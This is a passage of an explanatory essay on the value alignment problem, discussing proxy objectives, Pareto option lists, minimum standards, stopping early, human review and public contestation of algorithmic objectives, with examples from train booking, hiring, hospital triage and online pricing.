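In *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's 2025 book, Nyrup (2026) accepts the book's account of objectives but questions how much its account of principals can cover. Suppose a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. She never used the technology or delegated anything to it, and Nyrup argues that her exclusion is a core part of the injustice. The idea of an externality fits her case better than that of a principal because it covers people with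 no connection to the system. Somebody still has to look for those people.

### Offering several options or setting minimum standards

LaCroix thinks some systems face these difficulties more than others. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a system with a precise objective and few competing interests. When people dispute the objective, designers can optimize less or not at all.

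A program can let people choose for themselves by showing them several Pareto-optimal options. Each traveller can then decide how much a faster trip is worth, but comparing the options takes time, and the list grows quickly as the program considers more attributes. The list can also leave out good options. Suppose two trains take equally long and emit the same amount, but one costs 5 euros more and has a quiet carriage. A program that compares only price, time and emissions will drop the quiet train before the traveller sees it. Including options that score slightly worse on the compared attributes would help, but it would make the list longer. For a shared decision such as university admissions, someone must still choose one result for everybody.

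Minimum standards require less agreement than a single objective, since people can forbid an outcome without saying how much everything else is worth. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, recommend relying more on such limits, as legal systems do. They think limits can work better than a single objective when people disagree or act dishonestly, unless too many people push against them.

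That exception matters because an optimizer will go to the limit of a constraint whenever doing so raises its score. A standard therefore protects people only if barely meeting it is acceptable. In Nokhiz and colleagues' hiring example, no group's hiring rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the highest rate is 10%. If a program's score rises at all when it hires fewer people from another group, it will lower that group's rate to 8%.

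Standards that are each reasonable may also rule out every option when combined. A traveller who insists on paying less than 100 euros, arriving within eight hours and emitting less than 50 kg of CO2 must reject all four trips in the earlier example. Somebody then has to decide which standard to relax, and so has to make the trade-off that the standards were supposed to avoid.

### Stopping early or asking a person

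A program can also stop when it finds an option that is good enough, which limits the damage from rare, extreme errors. In the earlier example of a million options, a full search returned the one worthless option that the proxy overrated. If the other options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a program that picks at random among options scoring at least 90 returns the worthless one only about once in 100,000 tries. Otherwise, it returns an option within 10 points of the best.

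When errors are small and random, stopping early misses better options. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 options gave an expected value of 1.77. Taking the first option that scores above 1 gives only about 0.92, although it requires examining just four options on average. Stopping early also doesn't correct a consistent bias. A hospital that enrolled any patient with a high enough predicted cost would still overlook sick people who rarely see a doctor.

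Leaving the choice to a person works best when that person knows something the formula omits and has time to use it. Laufer and colleagues report that early users of an optimization method for investments got worse results from it than from human decisions, or even from dividing the money equally. The assets with the highest expected returns also tended to have the largest measurement errors, so the method invested too much in them. But human review does not always fix an algorithm's errors, as doctors who could override the hospital algorithm corrected little of its bias.

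Human attention also takes time and money. CNRS News describes an office that streamlines its work for permanent employees and then fails people in less secure situations. Staff could handle these cases separately, but the office would lose some of what it had saved. Dantzig's complaint also applies to staff decisions, because a person who gives no reasons is as hard to challenge as a secret formula. Requiring written reasons would make exceptions easier to check but slower to grant.

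### Letting people contest the objective

People affected by a decision often know about harms its designers missed. Before anyone assigned time slots for the water cooler, employees could have explained why they talked there. Consulting the people affected delays the decision, and those with more time, expertise or power will probably have more influence.

People can object to a decision only if they know it affects them. Parcoursup's applicants know they have used the platform and can compare results with their classmates. A Staples customer saw one price and had no reason to suspect that someone a few miles away saw another. Complaints alone would probably not have revealed the pattern, so outsiders need the right and the means to test such systems. Even then, exposure may not bring a remedy, since the pricing practices were legal apart from a few exceptions, such as race discrimination,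 according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*.

A consultation also achieves little if participants can discuss only the weights. Laufer and colleagues note that when objectives are contested or conflicting, it is sometimes right to refuse the tool. If a company consults its employees about water-cooler slots, they should be able to choose to have none.
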